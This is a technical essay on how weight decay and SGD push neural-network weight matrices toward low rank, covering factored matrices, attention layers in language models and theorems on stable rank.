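The rank tended to move in the predicted direction in all of these networks, and ResNet-18 also showed the learning-rate trend on three other image datasets. With λ = 0, batch size and learning rate had almost no effect on the rank. This is good evidence that fading matters, since without decay the first term of the identity never shrinks. *SGD with Weight Decay Secretly Minimizes the Ranks of Your Neural Networks* (Galanti, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the paper, concludes that weight decay is essential for the bias toward low rank. But not every low-rank layer needs weight decay, because some networks become low rank without it.

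The trends are weaker evidence for the other half of the argument, that rank falls because each batch adds only a few directions. All the runs of a given network lasted the same number of epochs, so runs with smaller batches also took more steps and had more decay. In one of the ResNet-18 batch-size sweeps, η was 0.005 and λ was 0.012. The researchers lowered the learning rate at epochs 60, 100 and 200, apparently tenfold each time, and stopped at epoch 500. Multiplying the shrink factors over the whole run gives the fraction of the initial random weights still present at the end, which is about 22% for B = 128, 5% for B = 64, 0.2% for B = 32, and less than 0.001% for B = 16 or below.

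The initial weights are a random matrix of full rank. The threshold count includes very weak directions, so initial noise that has shrunk to 22% of its original size can still keep the count high. Once weight decay erases this noise, the count falls, regardless of the rank of each batch gradient. This also explains the learning-rate and decay sweeps, because a higher η or λ erases the initial weights faster. It also predicts the flat result at λ = 0. A batch-size sweep with a fixed number of steps would distinguish between the two explanations for the batch-size effect.

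Galanti and colleagues' plots of singular values also suggest that the rank of the batches does not set the number of strong directions. If it did, there should be fewer large singular values at smaller batch sizes. In each layer, the singular values fall into a group of large values and a group of small ones, and the number in each group is generally independent of batch size. Smaller batches make the large values larger and the small ones smaller, until the small ones fall below the cutoff and no longer count toward the rank. Different versions of the paper give different cutoffs for what appears to be the same ResNet-18 sweep, so the direction of a trend within one plot is more trustworthy than the level of the rank.

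The theorem also treats η as constant, but training cuts the learning rate. After the third cut, a gradient's contribution to the weights fades a thousand times more slowly than at the start. In the ResNet-18 sweep above, it would then need almost 17 million steps to fade to 37% of its original size, and even the runs with B = 4 had fewer than 4 million steps left. The final weights therefore still contain much of what the network learned before the cuts. Galanti and colleagues checked that the norm ratio approaches 1 between epochs, but with such small steps it would be close to 1 almost regardless of what the network was doing.

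### Momentum, Adam and transformers

The argument also holds for SGD with momentum. In its usual form, this method keeps a running sum V of gradients and updates it by V ← βV + G + λW, then W ← W − ηV. Unrolling n steps still gives a combination of n recent gradients plus what remains of the old W and V, so the rank count is the same. The old terms fade faster than in plain SGD. When ηλ is small, the slowest-fading part shrinks by a fraction of about ηλ/(1 − β) per step, which is ten times the plain rate if β = 0.9 and makes the bound about ten times smaller. With ordinary settings, the bound is still roughly 770,000 at δ = 0.1. Galanti and colleagues repeated the decay sweep on the ten-layer network with momentum of 0.9 and found the same trend.

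The rank limit for SGD doesn't carry over to Adam, because Adam rescales each gradient entry separately, which can raise the rank of the update. For example, a batch of two examples could produce the gradient with rows (2, 1, −1), (1, 2, 1) and (−1, 1, 2), which has rank 2 because the middle row is the sum of the other two. After the usual correction for starting its averages at zero, Adam's first step divides each entry by its own size. This leaves the matrix of signs, with rows (1, 1, −1), (1, 1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1), which has rank 3. The effect is stronger in larger layers. In Gurung and Campbell's network, Adam's first update already had high rank at every batch size. AdamW's decay still shrinks old updates by the factor 1 − ηλ per step, but a sum of n recent updates has no useful limit on its rank if each of them can have full rank.

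Adam's updates can still have low effective rank. *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026) cites the observation that updates from Adam and from SGD with momentum are often nearly low rank. *Spectrally Targeted Muon* (2026) describes AdamW as building a matrix from many low-rank steps and Muon, which works on whole matrices, as writing a full-rank matrix in a single step. If the rank of the steps matters, Muon should leave weights with a less concentrated spectrum than Adam. In the first paper's experiments on a collection of 3D shapes, Muon's weights did have higher stable rank than Adam's in most layers of all three architectures. This fits the idea that low-rank steps lead to low-rank weights, though the two optimisers also differ in other ways, and an argument that Adam produces low-rank weights would have to be about effective rank from the start.

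Transformers, the networks behind language models, weaken the argument for a different reason. They split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each weight matrix multiplies every token's vector. Each token position therefore adds an outer product to the gradient, just as each patch does in a convolution. *Backward Lens* (2024) proves that the gradient from a sequence of n inputs has rank at most n. *DAGER* (2024) describes an attack that uses this limit against systems in which users share gradients instead of their private text. If a batch has fewer tokens than the layer is wide, the gradient spans only part of the space, and the attacker can test which tokens' vectors lie in that part. The attack recovered the text of batches of up to 128 sequences almost perfectly.

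Large language models train on far more tokens per step. In a layer 4,096 units wide, two sequences of 2,048 tokens are enough for a gradient of full rank. Extra tokens add directions to the gradient, but these contribute unequally. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) measured the gradient of the loss with respect to a language model's output scores, a matrix with one row per token. Fewer than 1,000 directions accounted for 70% of it, but reaching 99.9% took up to 30,000 in a batch of 500,000 tokens. Even the small vision transformer in the sweeps has 64 patches per image, and its most favourable batch setting, B = 2 and η = 0.04, gives a bound of about 9.6 million at δ = 0.1. Any low effective rank in such a network must come from the directions of its gradients.

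## Why does decay on multiplied matrices favour low rank?

The way weight matrices multiply each other explains low effective rank in some layers of ordinary size better than counting the directions in each gradient does. When a network multiplies two weight matrices with no nonlinear function in between, an L2 penalty on the two factors amounts to a nuclear-norm penalty on their product, which drives small singular values to zero. Attention layers in transformers contain two such products, though measurements on real models disagree about how much rank these products lose.

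### Two factors and the nuclear norm

Suppose a network uses two numbers a and b only through their product w = ab, and decay shrinks both. Many pairs give the same w, but their L2 penalties, (λ/2)(a² + b²), can differ. For w = 0.6, a² + b² is 36.01 for the pair (6, 0.1) and 1.2 for a = b = √0.6. Since (|a| − |b|)² is never negative, a² + b² is at least 2|ab|, with equality when |a| = |b|. The smallest L2 penalty for a given w is therefore λ|w|.

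A penalty on w itself would be (λ/2)w², whose slope, λw, shrinks with w, so it never pushes w exactly to zero. The slope of λ|w| keeps the same magnitude, λ, however small w becomes.

The same holds for matrices. Let W = ABᵀ, with singular value decomposition USVᵀ. Then

‖ABᵀ‖_* ≤ ‖A‖·‖B‖ ≤ ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²)

where ‖·‖_* is the nuclear norm. To see the first step, note that the nuclear norm is the trace of S = UᵀABᵀV, which is the sum of the products of matching entries in UᵀA and VᵀB. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds this sum by ‖UᵀA‖·‖VᵀB‖, and multiplying by Uᵀ or Vᵀ cannot make a matrix larger. The second step is the inequality for two numbers again.

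Both steps become equalities when AᵀA = BᵀB, called the balance condition, which means that any two columns of A have the same inner product as the matching columns of B. The two factors then have the same singular values, the square roots of those of W, and ‖A‖² = ‖B‖² = ‖W‖_*. Every W has a balanced factorisation, provided the factors have enough columns. *Task-Driven Kernel Flows* (2026) uses this to prove that minimising a loss plus (λ/2)(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) over the factors is equivalent to minimising the loss plus λ‖W‖_* over the product.

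Unlike decay on a single matrix, decay on two multiplied matrices favours low rank. An ordinary L2 penalty is the same for a matrix with singular values 7.07 and 0 as for one with 5 and 5, but their nuclear norms are 7.07 and 10, so decay on two factors favours the rank-1 matrix.

Training also reaches balance without any special choice of factors. Let G be minus the gradient of the loss with respect to W. At a stationary point, the pull of the loss on each factor cancels the pull of decay:

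λA = GB and λB = GᵀA

Multiplying the first equation by Aᵀ gives λAᵀA = AᵀGB. Transposing the second and multiplying by B gives λBᵀB = AᵀGB. So AᵀA = BᵀB at every stationary point, for any data and any differentiable loss. Kobayashi and colleagues prove that a pair of factors is a local minimum exactly when AᵀA = BᵀB and the product is a local minimum of the nuclear-norm problem among matrices of the rank the factors allow. Splitting W into factors therefore adds no bad local minima, though the loss may still have some of its own.

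### How fast the two penalties merge

Few large networks train until they reach a stationary point, so the more useful result concerns what happens on the way. Kobayashi and colleagues study gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, in which time t is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. The factors move according to

dA/dt = GB − λA and dB/dt = GᵀA − λB

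Write D = AᵀA − BᵀB for the imbalance. In its derivative, the loss contributes AᵀGB + BᵀGᵀA to both AᵀA and BᵀB, and these terms cancel. What remains is dD/dt = −2λD, so

D(t) = D(0)·e^(−2λt)

The imbalance D shrinks exponentially whatever the loss. Kobayashi and colleagues also prove that the difference between ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) and ‖ABᵀ‖_* is at most √‖D‖_* times the average of ‖A‖_* and ‖B‖_*. If A and B stay bounded, the gap between the two losses therefore shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λt). Under gradient flow, A and B stay bounded if the loss is bounded below. A loss such as −‖ABᵀ‖² can make them blow up, but such losses are rare outside reinforcement learning. With momentum and noise, the imbalance also shrinks exponentially until it reaches a floor set by the noise.

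With the common SGD settings η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the bound on the gap falls to 37% of its initial value after 20,000 steps. An old gradient's contribution to the weights shrinks by the same factor in that time.

Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that pressure toward low rank begins long before convergence. That is right, but the pressure takes time to have an effect. For balanced factors, each singular value of the product obeys

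dσ_i/dt = 2σ_i(g_i − λ), where g_i = u_iᵀGv_i

Here g_i is the strength with which the loss pushes σ_i upward. A single matrix obeys dσ_i/dt = g_i − λσ_i instead, so when σ_i is small, the loss still acts at full strength and decay is negligible. In the product, σ_i multiplies both terms, so a direction survives only if g_i is at least λ.

The ratio of two singular values in the product changes at a rate that depends on g_i − g_j, and λ cancels out. Decay therefore concentrates the spectrum indirectly. It shrinks every direction by the same factor, then the loss gradient increases the useful ones again while the others keep shrinking. If training ends before decay has shrunk the weights much, the spectrum will probably change little.

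### A worked example

If M is a single matrix trained on the loss ½‖M − diag(1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2)‖² with weight decay λ = 0.4, decay only divides each target singular value by 1 + λ = 1.4. The weakest direction still holds 0.04/2.2 = 1.8% of the energy, so R_0.01 = 5, the same as for the target.

If M = ABᵀ and weight decay applies to both factors, each direction contributes ½(σ − s)² + λσ to the loss. The slope, σ − s + λ, is zero at σ = s − λ. When s ≤ λ, the slope is positive for every σ > 0, so the minimum is at zero. Decay on the factors therefore subtracts λ = 0.4 from each singular value and stops at zero, an operation called soft-thresholding. The resulting singular values are (0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0, 0). The third direction holds 0.04/0.56 ≈ 7% of the energy, so R_0.01 = 3.

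| Form of M | Singular values | R_0.1 | R_0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 3 | 5 |
| Single matrix | 0.71, 0.57, 0.43, 0.29, 0.14 | 3 | 5 |
| Product of two | 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0, 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Product of three | 0.49, 0, 0, 0, 0 (or all zero) | 1 | 1 |

Kobayashi and colleagues ran gradient descent on this problem with two 5×5 factors. After 1,000 steps, each singular value of the product had fallen linearly with λ and vanished once λ reached its target value. The caption of their plot omits the ½ in the loss, without which decay would subtract only λ/2. When a direction's target equals λ exactly, as with the fourth one here, its singular value follows dσ/dt = −2σ², so it shrinks like 1/(2t) instead of exponentially.

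In this example, the effective rank also depends on which matrix one measures. The factors have singular values √0.6, √0.4 and √0.2, and their weakest surviving direction holds 17% of their energy, so their R_0.1 is 3, while the product's is 2. Measuring only the factors would understate the concentration in the product, which is the matrix the network uses.

Thresholding worsens the fit because the strongest direction also loses 0.4. Andriianov and colleagues deliberately apply the same kind of subtraction to whole weight matrices, whereas here it is a side effect.

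### More than two layers

Now let a network multiply L matrices, W = W_L···W_1, again with nothing nonlinear in between. At any stationary point, neighbouring layers are balanced in the same sense, so all L layers have the same nonzero singular values. Since their product has singular values σ_i, each layer's must be σ_i^(1/L). Each layer then has an energy of Σσ_i^(2/L), and the total penalty is

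(λ/2)·L·Σσ_i^(2/L)

The Schatten-p norm of a matrix is (Σσ_i^p)^(1/p), so this is a penalty on the Schatten norm with p = 2/L. For p below 1 it is only a quasi-norm, because the triangle inequality fails. The penalty is the ordinary L2 penalty when L = 1 and the nuclear norm when L = 2. As L grows, σ^(2/L) approaches 1 for every nonzero σ, so the penalty comes close to counting the nonzero singular values. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (Ledent, Alves and Lei, 2025) cites this equivalence as one motivation for studying the rank of trained layers.

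Kobayashi and colleagues extend their convergence result to L layers. The gap is at most proportional to the L-th root of the imbalance, so the guaranteed convergence rate falls from λ for two layers to 2λ/L for L layers.

Depth also creates separate local minima. With three factors and λ = 0.4, the regularised loss for a direction in the example is ½(σ − s)² + 0.6σ^(2/3). A nonzero minimum exists only if s is above about 0.88, so every direction except the strongest vanishes. The strongest has two local minima, one at σ = 0.49 with a loss of 0.503 and one at zero with 0.500. Gradient descent could end in either, depending on where it starts.

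The minimum at zero exists for any target and any positive λ. The gradient on one factor is multiplied by the other two, so near zero it shrinks with the square of their size. Decay shrinks only in proportion to the factor's own size, so it is always stronger than the gradient close enough to zero.

### One-way jumps under SGD

There are several local minima of different rank, and the noise in SGD can affect which one training reaches. In *Implicit Bias of SGD in L2-Regularized Linear DNNs*, Wang and Jacot (2024) studied this for matrix completion, the task of filling in the missing entries of a matrix from a few known ones. Their networks multiply three or more matrices, and each SGD step uses one known entry, drawn at random.

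For each rank r, let B_r be a region of weight settings that are nearly balanced, bounded in size and close to rank r or lower. With small enough learning rates, SGD provably enters B_r eventually from any starting point and never leaves, so rank can fall but not rise.

Once SGD reaches a low-rank region, it cannot leave, because the gradient along a very weak direction is nearly zero and decay keeps that direction weak. SGD can enter such a region by chance. If it draws entries from only r columns for T steps in a row, the other columns of the last matrix get no gradient and decay to almost nothing. This happens with probability at least (r/d)^T, where d is the smaller side of the matrix and T is of order 1/(ηλ), up to logarithmic factors. The mechanism is the same fading that occurs with SGD's low-rank steps, except that here the gradients repeat the same directions by chance.

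Wang and Jacot tested the prediction on a 2×2 matrix with rows (1, ?) and (ε, 1). Filling the gap with 1/ε gives rank 1, and any other value gives rank 2. When ε is small, plain gradient descent almost always puts a small number there. With ε = 0.25, they trained a three-layer linear network using SGD with η = 0.2 and λ = 0.2 (0.1 in their convention), and the second singular value collapsed after about 2,000 steps. They also branched off runs at different times and continued them with much weaker noise and decay to fit the data properly. Only the runs that branched after the collapse recovered the missing entry. At ε = 0.1, none of five three-layer networks jumped to rank 1 within the time allowed, while all five four-layer networks did so within 5,000 steps.

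The experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. With these settings 1/(ηλ) is 25, and for T = 25 the theorem guarantees a probability of one in 34 million. Wang and Jacot concede that the average wait "can easily be absurdly large". Their proof also assumes that SGD draws entries independently. In practice people shuffle the data and use each example once per epoch, so a lucky run of similar examples has to fit inside an epoch.

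The jumps also don't stop at the right rank, so SGD eventually reaches B_1 even if the true matrix has rank 10. If this mechanism operates in real networks, long enough training with strong decay would remove directions that the task needs.

### Where attention layers multiply matrices

An attention layer lets each token in a text collect information from other tokens. It represents each token as a vector e. For each pair of tokens, the layer computes a score from a key vector W_K e_i and a query vector W_Q e_j:

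score = (W_K e_i)ᵀ(W_Q e_j) = e_iᵀ(W_KᵀW_Q)e_j

The scores determine how much of PW_V e_i the layer adds to token j's vector, where W_V produces a "value" and P projects it back to the original size. In standard attention, the loss depends on W_K and W_Q only through W_KᵀW_Q, and on P and W_V only through PW_V. Both are products of the kind analysed above. Other nonlinear parts of the network don't affect this argument, because the proofs allow the loss to be any differentiable function of the product.

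Each layer has several heads, which do this in parallel with smaller matrices. The models that Kobayashi and colleagues trained on the Pile, a large public text collection, have vectors of length 756 and 12 heads with keys of length 64. The product W_KᵀW_Q for one head is 756×756, but its rank cannot exceed 64. In papers, "full rank" for such a product means a rank equal to the head's key length.

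### What Kobayashi and colleagues measured

The Pile models have 125 million parameters and follow GPT-3's design and training recipe. Kobayashi and colleagues trained them with AdamW, varying the decay on the attention matrices from 0 to 0.25 and holding the decay elsewhere fixed. They measured the 95% pseudo-rank of W_KᵀW_Q and PW_V, averaged over the heads in each layer. Stronger decay lowered the rank of both products in each of the three layers they plotted. The common default of λ = 0.1 already gave noticeably lower rank than no decay.

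They found the same ordering in a vision transformer (ViT) trained on ImageNet photographs for 24 hours, and in a two-layer attention-only network that had to recall which token followed another earlier in a sequence. In the recall network, the imbalance between P and W_V vanished during training, and faster with stronger decay, as the theory predicts.

These experiments isolate the effect of decay on attention matrices well, because only that decay changed between runs. The models trained on a stream of text or images with typical settings, so the experiments also show that the effect does not depend on training to convergence.

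The evidence from Meta's language model Llama 2 7B is indirect, because Kobayashi and colleagues examined the published weights without retraining the model or reporting its rank. They found that matching rows of W_K and W_Q mostly have equal lengths, as do matching rows of W_V and columns of P. The nuclear norm of each product is also close to its upper bound, ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) for factors A and B.

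The Llama 2 result is weak evidence about rank, because random matrices of the same shape pass the same tests. Each head's key and query matrices are 128×4,096. Random matrices that wide have nearly perpendicular rows of nearly equal length, so two of them with the same variance are almost balanced before training begins. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, the nuclear norm of their product is within about 1% of the bound. Gradient flow preserves this balance even when λ = 0, because D stays at its starting value. The result supports the claim that decay acts on these products as a nuclear-norm penalty, but it doesn't show how far their rank fell.

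### Near full rank in OLMo-2

Han and colleagues repeated the measurement on newer and larger models and found a much smaller effect at the default decay. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the design of OLMo-2-1B, a language model with public code and data, at eleven decay values from 0 to 1. Each run used 20 training tokens per parameter. They also used the 95% pseudo-rank, so the choice of measure doesn't explain the disagreement.

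Rank fell steadily as weight decay increased, as in the earlier work. But at λ = 0.1, both products were still close to full rank. At λ = 1.0, the rank of W_KᵀW_Q had roughly halved, while PW_V was still close to full rank. With the Llama-2 design, the rank of PW_V stayed essentially stable up to λ = 1.0, then collapsed along with the model's performance.

The pseudo-rank described as "close to full rank" is about what untrained weights would have. These heads have keys of length 128 and token vectors of length 2,048, and the Marchenko–Pastur law gives a 95% pseudo-rank of about 0.93 for a product of two random matrices of that shape.

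### Why the results differ

The two sets of runs differ most clearly in how much decay the weights went through. The total decay is the sum of ηλ over all steps, and e raised to minus this total is the share of the initial weights that survives. Kobayashi and colleagues' runs had a peak learning rate of 0.001 and about 103,000 steps. Han and colleagues' runs had a peak learning rate of 0.0004 and used 22 times as many tokens per step, so they took only about 14,300 steps. The table gives totals calculated from the published learning-rate schedules.

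| Run | λ | Total ηλ | Initial weights left | Rank of the attention products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M on the Pile (Kobayashi and colleagues) | 0.1 | 5.6 | 0.4% | noticeably reduced |
| OLMo-2-1B, 20 tokens per parameter (Han and colleagues) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 73% | near full |
| The same | 1.0 | 3.1 | 4% | W_KᵀW_Q roughly halved, PW_V near full |
| OLMo-2-1B, 140 tokens per parameter (Han and colleagues) | 0.1 | 2 to 4 | 2% to 14% | lower than at 20 tokens per parameter |

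The same λ = 0.1 therefore meant about 18 times as much decay in the Pile models. With a total of 0.3, the two penalties have barely had time to act, and the rank should hardly move. This explains most of the table, including the longer OLMo-2 run. (Its range is wide because the length of the final phase, in which the learning rate falls to zero, affects the total.)

Han and colleagues found that the attention products of the fully trained OLMo-2-1B model are also nearly full rank, which does not fit this explanation. *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches Between a Language Model* (2026) gives the official OLMo-2 configuration as λ = 0.1, a peak learning rate of 0.0004 and 4 trillion tokens. At the 7B version's 4.2 million tokens per step, total decay is about 25. A similar schedule would have erased the 1B model's initial weights, yet its rank stayed high. Han and colleagues suggest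 that the shape of the learning-rate schedule matters, since the run with 140 tokens per parameter held its learning rate constant for longer than the others. Alternatively, in a small model trained on trillions of tokens, every direction may be useful enough to meet the survival condition g_i ≥ λ, so decay would remove none of them.

According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), OLMo-2 modifies standard attention with QK-norm, which rescales each key and query to a standard size before computing the score. The rescaling of a query depends on W_Q alone, so the loss is no longer a function of W_KᵀW_Q and the balance argument fails.

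Li (2026) explains in *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* that if multiplying W_Q by a constant leaves the output unchanged, the gradient of the loss is perpendicular to W_Q, while decay pulls along W_Q. Decay then changes the size of the matrix but has no direct effect on its shape. It can still affect the shape indirectly, since a step of the same length turns a smaller matrix further.

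Li trained a two-layer transformer with QK-norm to add numbers modulo 97. Under ordinary decay, the stable rank of the key and query matrices stayed near 25, but under a penalty close to the nuclear norm, it fell from about 35 to about 3 within 500 steps. The paper is a preliminary draft and tests only one small task, but the geometric argument doesn't depend on the experiment.

QK-norm plausibly explains why OLMo-2 resists low rank at λ = 0.1. But QK-norm alone should make W_KᵀW_Q resist more than PW_V, and Han and colleagues found the opposite. OLMo-2 also normalises the output of each attention layer, which makes the loss nearly independent of the overall size of PW_V and could protect its rank too. However, the Llama-2 design has neither kind of normalisation and showed the same asymmetry, even more strongly. The simplest explanation is that the loss depends on nearly all directions of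 PW_V with similar strength, and on those of W_KᵀW_Q much less evenly. This would also explain the sudden collapse, because all the directions of PW_V would drop below the threshold at about the same λ.

The proofs cover gradient flow on a loss with an L2 penalty, with extensions to momentum and noise, but these language models all used AdamW. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, proved that if full-batch AdamW converges, it reaches a stationary point of the loss without the L2 penalty, under the constraint that no weight exceeds 1/λ in size. At λ = 0.1 the limit is 10, which is so much larger than typical weights that it hardly restricts them.

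Kobayashi and colleagues argue that AdamW has the same stationary points as training with an L2 penalty, provided the weights are well below 1/λ. But the equivalent penalty has coefficient ελ, where ε is the tiny constant in Adam's denominator. They used ε = 10⁻⁸, so λ = 0.1 corresponds to a penalty of 10⁻⁹, and soft-thresholding by that amount would remove nothing significant.

The rank reduction that they measured must therefore arise before AdamW settles, while noisy gradients keep its denominator √v far above ε. If √v has roughly the same value c across both factors, the AdamW step can be rewritten as

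η(m/c + λW) = (η/c)(m + cλW)

This is a gradient step with an L2 penalty of coefficient cλ, so the effective penalty grows with the size of the gradients, including their noise. Larger batches give less noisy gradients. Averaging over 22 times as many tokens could make c up to 4.7 times smaller in the same network, which would weaken the nuclear-norm penalty in the OLMo-2 runs further, on top of the difference in total decay. Varying the batch size while holding total decay fixed would test this directly, but neither group did so.

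## What rank do fully trained networks have in theory?

A nonlinear function separates most weight matrices from the next one, so the nuclear-norm argument does not apply to them. The theorems for these networks mostly describe the end of training, at a stationary point or at a global minimum, where the loss plus penalty is as low as it can be. Some conclude that layers have rank one or two, others conclude that the rank is about the number of classes, and one concludes that low rank does not occur. The results differ because the theorems make different assumptions, some of which no useful network can meet.

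At a stationary point, the pull of the loss on a layer cancels the pull of decay:

λW = −(average over the N training examples of g_i h_iᵀ)

Here g_i h_iᵀ is the rank-one gradient for example i, where h_i is the layer's input and g_i is the vector of loss derivatives at its output. The rank of W is therefore at most the number of linearly independent vectors among the h_i, and the same bound holds for the g_i. With 50,000 examples and a layer 512 units wide, neither bound forces W to have low rank unless the h_i or the g_i span only a few dimensions. A theorem that derives low rank from stationarity has to show why they would.

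### When every batch gradient is small

In *Towards Better Generalization*, Chen, Yi and Yang study a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which replace negative numbers with zero) and a single output, trained on squared error. They assume that after training, the gradient of the loss plus penalty has norm at most ε for every possible batch of B examples. The first weight matrix W is then within 2Bε/λ of a rank-one matrix.

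The proof is short. Write G_i for the gradient of example i's loss, which has rank one.

1. Take two batches that differ in a single example. The decay term is the same in both, so subtracting their gradients leaves (G_i − G_j)/B, which has norm at most 2ε. All the G_i are therefore within 2Bε of each other.
2. Fix one example and a batch that contains it. The batch's average loss gradient differs from G_1 by at most 2(B − 1)ε, because example 1 itself contributes no difference.
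3. That average plus λW has norm at most ε, so λW is within (2B − 1)ε of −G_1. Dividing by λ gives the result.

The published proof derives 2B + 1 but then drops the 1. Including example 1 in the batch fixes this. If the decay coefficient c_i varies by example, the subtraction in step 1 also leaves a multiple of W, and W is close to −(G_i − G_j)/(c_i − c_j), which has rank at most two. Ordinary weight decay uses the same coefficient for all examples, so the rank-one version applies.

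The assumption is much stronger than it looks. If ε = 0, then G_i = −λW for every example i. Every row of G_i is a multiple of the input x_i, so every row of W is a multiple of every training input. If two training inputs are not parallel, W must be zero, and the network gives the same output for every input.

A positive ε does not help much. If two training inputs lie on lines at an angle φ, W has to be close both to a matrix with rows along one line and to a matrix with rows along the other. This forces 2Bε/λ to be at least sin(φ/2) times ‖W‖. With two perpendicular training inputs, the theorem cannot guarantee a relative error below 71%. To guarantee 10%, every pair of inputs would have to lie on lines within about 11.5° of each other.

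On a housing-price dataset with B = 16, most batch gradients in the last epoch had norms below 2, and the largest was below 12. Chen, Yi and Yang call these small because a random matrix of the same size has a norm of about 26. But the gradient norms should be compared with λ‖W‖/2B. Even at λ = 1, an ε of 12 gives a bound of 384 on the distance from W to a low-rank matrix. That bound is informative only if ‖W‖ is larger than 384, since the zero matrix is always at distance ‖W‖. At the ordinary settings B = 128 and λ = 0.0005, the bound is 512,000·ε.

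Their networks reached a stable rank close to one only at strong decay. On the housing data this happened at λ = 0.1 and λ = 1, while at 0.01 and below the layer was almost full rank. The total decay over training explains this threshold better than the theorem does. Under the published schedule it is about 33λ, which shrinks the random initial weights to 72% of their original size at λ = 0.01 but to 4% at λ = 0.1. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the stable rank fell from 600 at λ = 0.00001 to about 1 at λ = 1. A random matrix of that layer's shape has a stable rank of about 590, so the weakest decay had hardly changed the layer's stable rank. The batch size had only a weak effect, although the bound is proportional to it.

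The network's single output better explains the rank-one result. For this network, g_i is the prediction error times the output weights of the hidden units active on example i. If the same units were active on every example, all the g_i would be parallel, and W would have rank one at any stationary point, whatever the inputs. In general, its rank is at most the number of distinct activation patterns in the training set.

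### Many layers and one output

Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori (2025), in *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks*, use the same equation for deep networks with one output and logistic loss, a standard loss for two classes. They call it alignment because the weights point exactly opposite to the gradient of the loss. The version published under the same title at the AISTATS conference (2026) states the results directly for stationary points, regardless of how training reached them.

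A network with no nonlinear functions has no activation patterns to vary, so every layer has rank at most one for any data.

For ReLU networks without bias terms, the proven result is weaker. Multiplying one layer's weights by a positive constant multiplies the output by the same constant. Taking the inner product of both sides of the stationary equation with W_k therefore shows that λ‖W_k‖² equals a quantity that depends only on the network's outputs and the labels. This quantity is the same for every k, so all layers have the same Frobenius norm, say ρ.

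Equal norms lead to a rank bound. On an input of length at most one, the output can't exceed the product of the layers' spectral norms, and the right-hand side can't exceed the largest output. The product of the spectral norms is therefore at least λρ², which makes their average at least (λρ²)^(1/L) for L layers. Dividing by ρ, and bounding ρ by the training loss ℓ, gives

average over layers of σ_1/‖W_k‖ ≥ √(λ / ℓ^(1/2 − 1/L))

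The ratio σ_1/‖W‖ is one over the square root of the stable rank, so the bound limits the stable rank on average. (Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori use "stable rank" for ‖W‖/σ_1, without the square.) The bound tightens as λ grows and requires no assumption about batch gradients or a good fit.

For λ = 0.0005, ten layers and a training loss of 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.056. If all layers had the same stable rank, it would be at most about 317. A random square matrix has a higher stable rank than this only if it is wider than about 1,270. The average also doesn't determine the rank of each layer. For example, an average of 0.5 is compatible with half the layers having rank one and the other half having any rank.

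A small test used networks with two hidden layers of 10 units, trained on 1,000 random inputs labeled by a rapidly oscillating function. The average ratio rose with λ even when the network misclassified many examples. So strong decay lowers the stable rank whether or not the network has learned the task.

They also measured six pretrained language models, including Phi-2 and GPT-J, and found ratios far smaller than the matrices' dimensions. This is weak evidence of low rank, because even a random 4,096×4,096 matrix has a ratio of only 32. The equal-norm prediction roughly held for the combined attention matrices and the two fully connected matrices in each block. It failed for the attention output matrices, and they have no explanation for this.

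### Depth helps, and shallow networks can resist

Timor, Vardi and Shamir (2022) prove in *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks* that, in sufficiently deep ReLU networks, the smallest weights that fit the training data exactly have low stable rank on average. These are roughly the weights at a global minimum of the loss with very weak weight decay.

The argument compares the network with a cheap alternative. Suppose a shallow network with L₀ layers, each of norm at most C, already fits the data. To build a network with L layers, append L − L₀ layers that just pass the output along. If the output is never negative, one unit can carry it, and each extra layer is a rank-one matrix of norm 1. Spreading the scale evenly gives every layer a norm of at most C^(L₀/L), so the smallest solution can't be larger than that. But its spectral norms must average at least 1 to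 produce an output of 1 from an input of length one. The average of σ_1/‖W‖ is therefore at least

(1/C)^(L₀/L)

With C = 5 and L₀ = 3, this is 0.2 for a three-layer network and 0.85 for a thirty-layer one. If the layers are alike, their stable rank is at most 25 in the three-layer network and 1.4 in the thirty-layer one. When labels can be +1 or −1, the extra layers need two units, one for each sign, and the stable rank approaches 2 instead of 1 as depth grows.

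Depth lowers the rank here because the extra layers contribute little to fitting the data. The result gives no reason to expect low rank in the layers needed for the fit, and it concerns networks with one output.

Timor and colleagues also prove a negative result, and I think it is the more instructive of the two.

One example is a ReLU network with two hidden units, trained on two inputs in the plane between 90° and 180° apart, with two independent target vectors. The network can always fit this data with a first matrix of rank one, in which the two units point in opposite directions and each responds to one input. But if gradient flow without weight decay starts from small weights and reaches zero loss, the first matrix always has rank two. A unit that is active on only one input receives gradients only along that input, so the two units drift toward the two inputs, which are not opposite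 to each other. With a probability of at least 12.5% to 50%, depending on the angle between the inputs, the final matrix is not close to rank one by any reasonable measure.

Adding weight decay would not change this. The L2 penalty for a unit with input weights w and output weights v is at least λ‖w‖‖v‖. For inputs 120° apart and targets of length one, the smallest penalty for a rank-one fit is 15% higher than the penalty for the fit with one unit along each input, so the smallest weights that fit the data in this shallow network have rank two.

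### Classes that shrink to points

The layer inputs h_i can also repeat. In a classifier trained well past zero training error, the feature vectors (the outputs of a layer) for images of the same class often move toward their class mean. This is the first of four properties that researchers call neural collapse. The second is that the K class means spread out as evenly as possible, at right angles to each other in a network without bias terms. The third is that the weights line up with the class means, and the fourth is that the network assigns each input to the class with the nearest mean.

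Zangrando, Deidda and colleagues (2024) show in *Provable Emergence of Deep Neural Collapse and Low-Rank Bias* that if all examples of a class enter a layer as the same vector with the same label, then at a stationary point that layer and all later ones have rank at most K, the number of classes. Examples of the same class contribute the same g_i h_iᵀ, so the gradient is a sum of only K distinct rank-one matrices.

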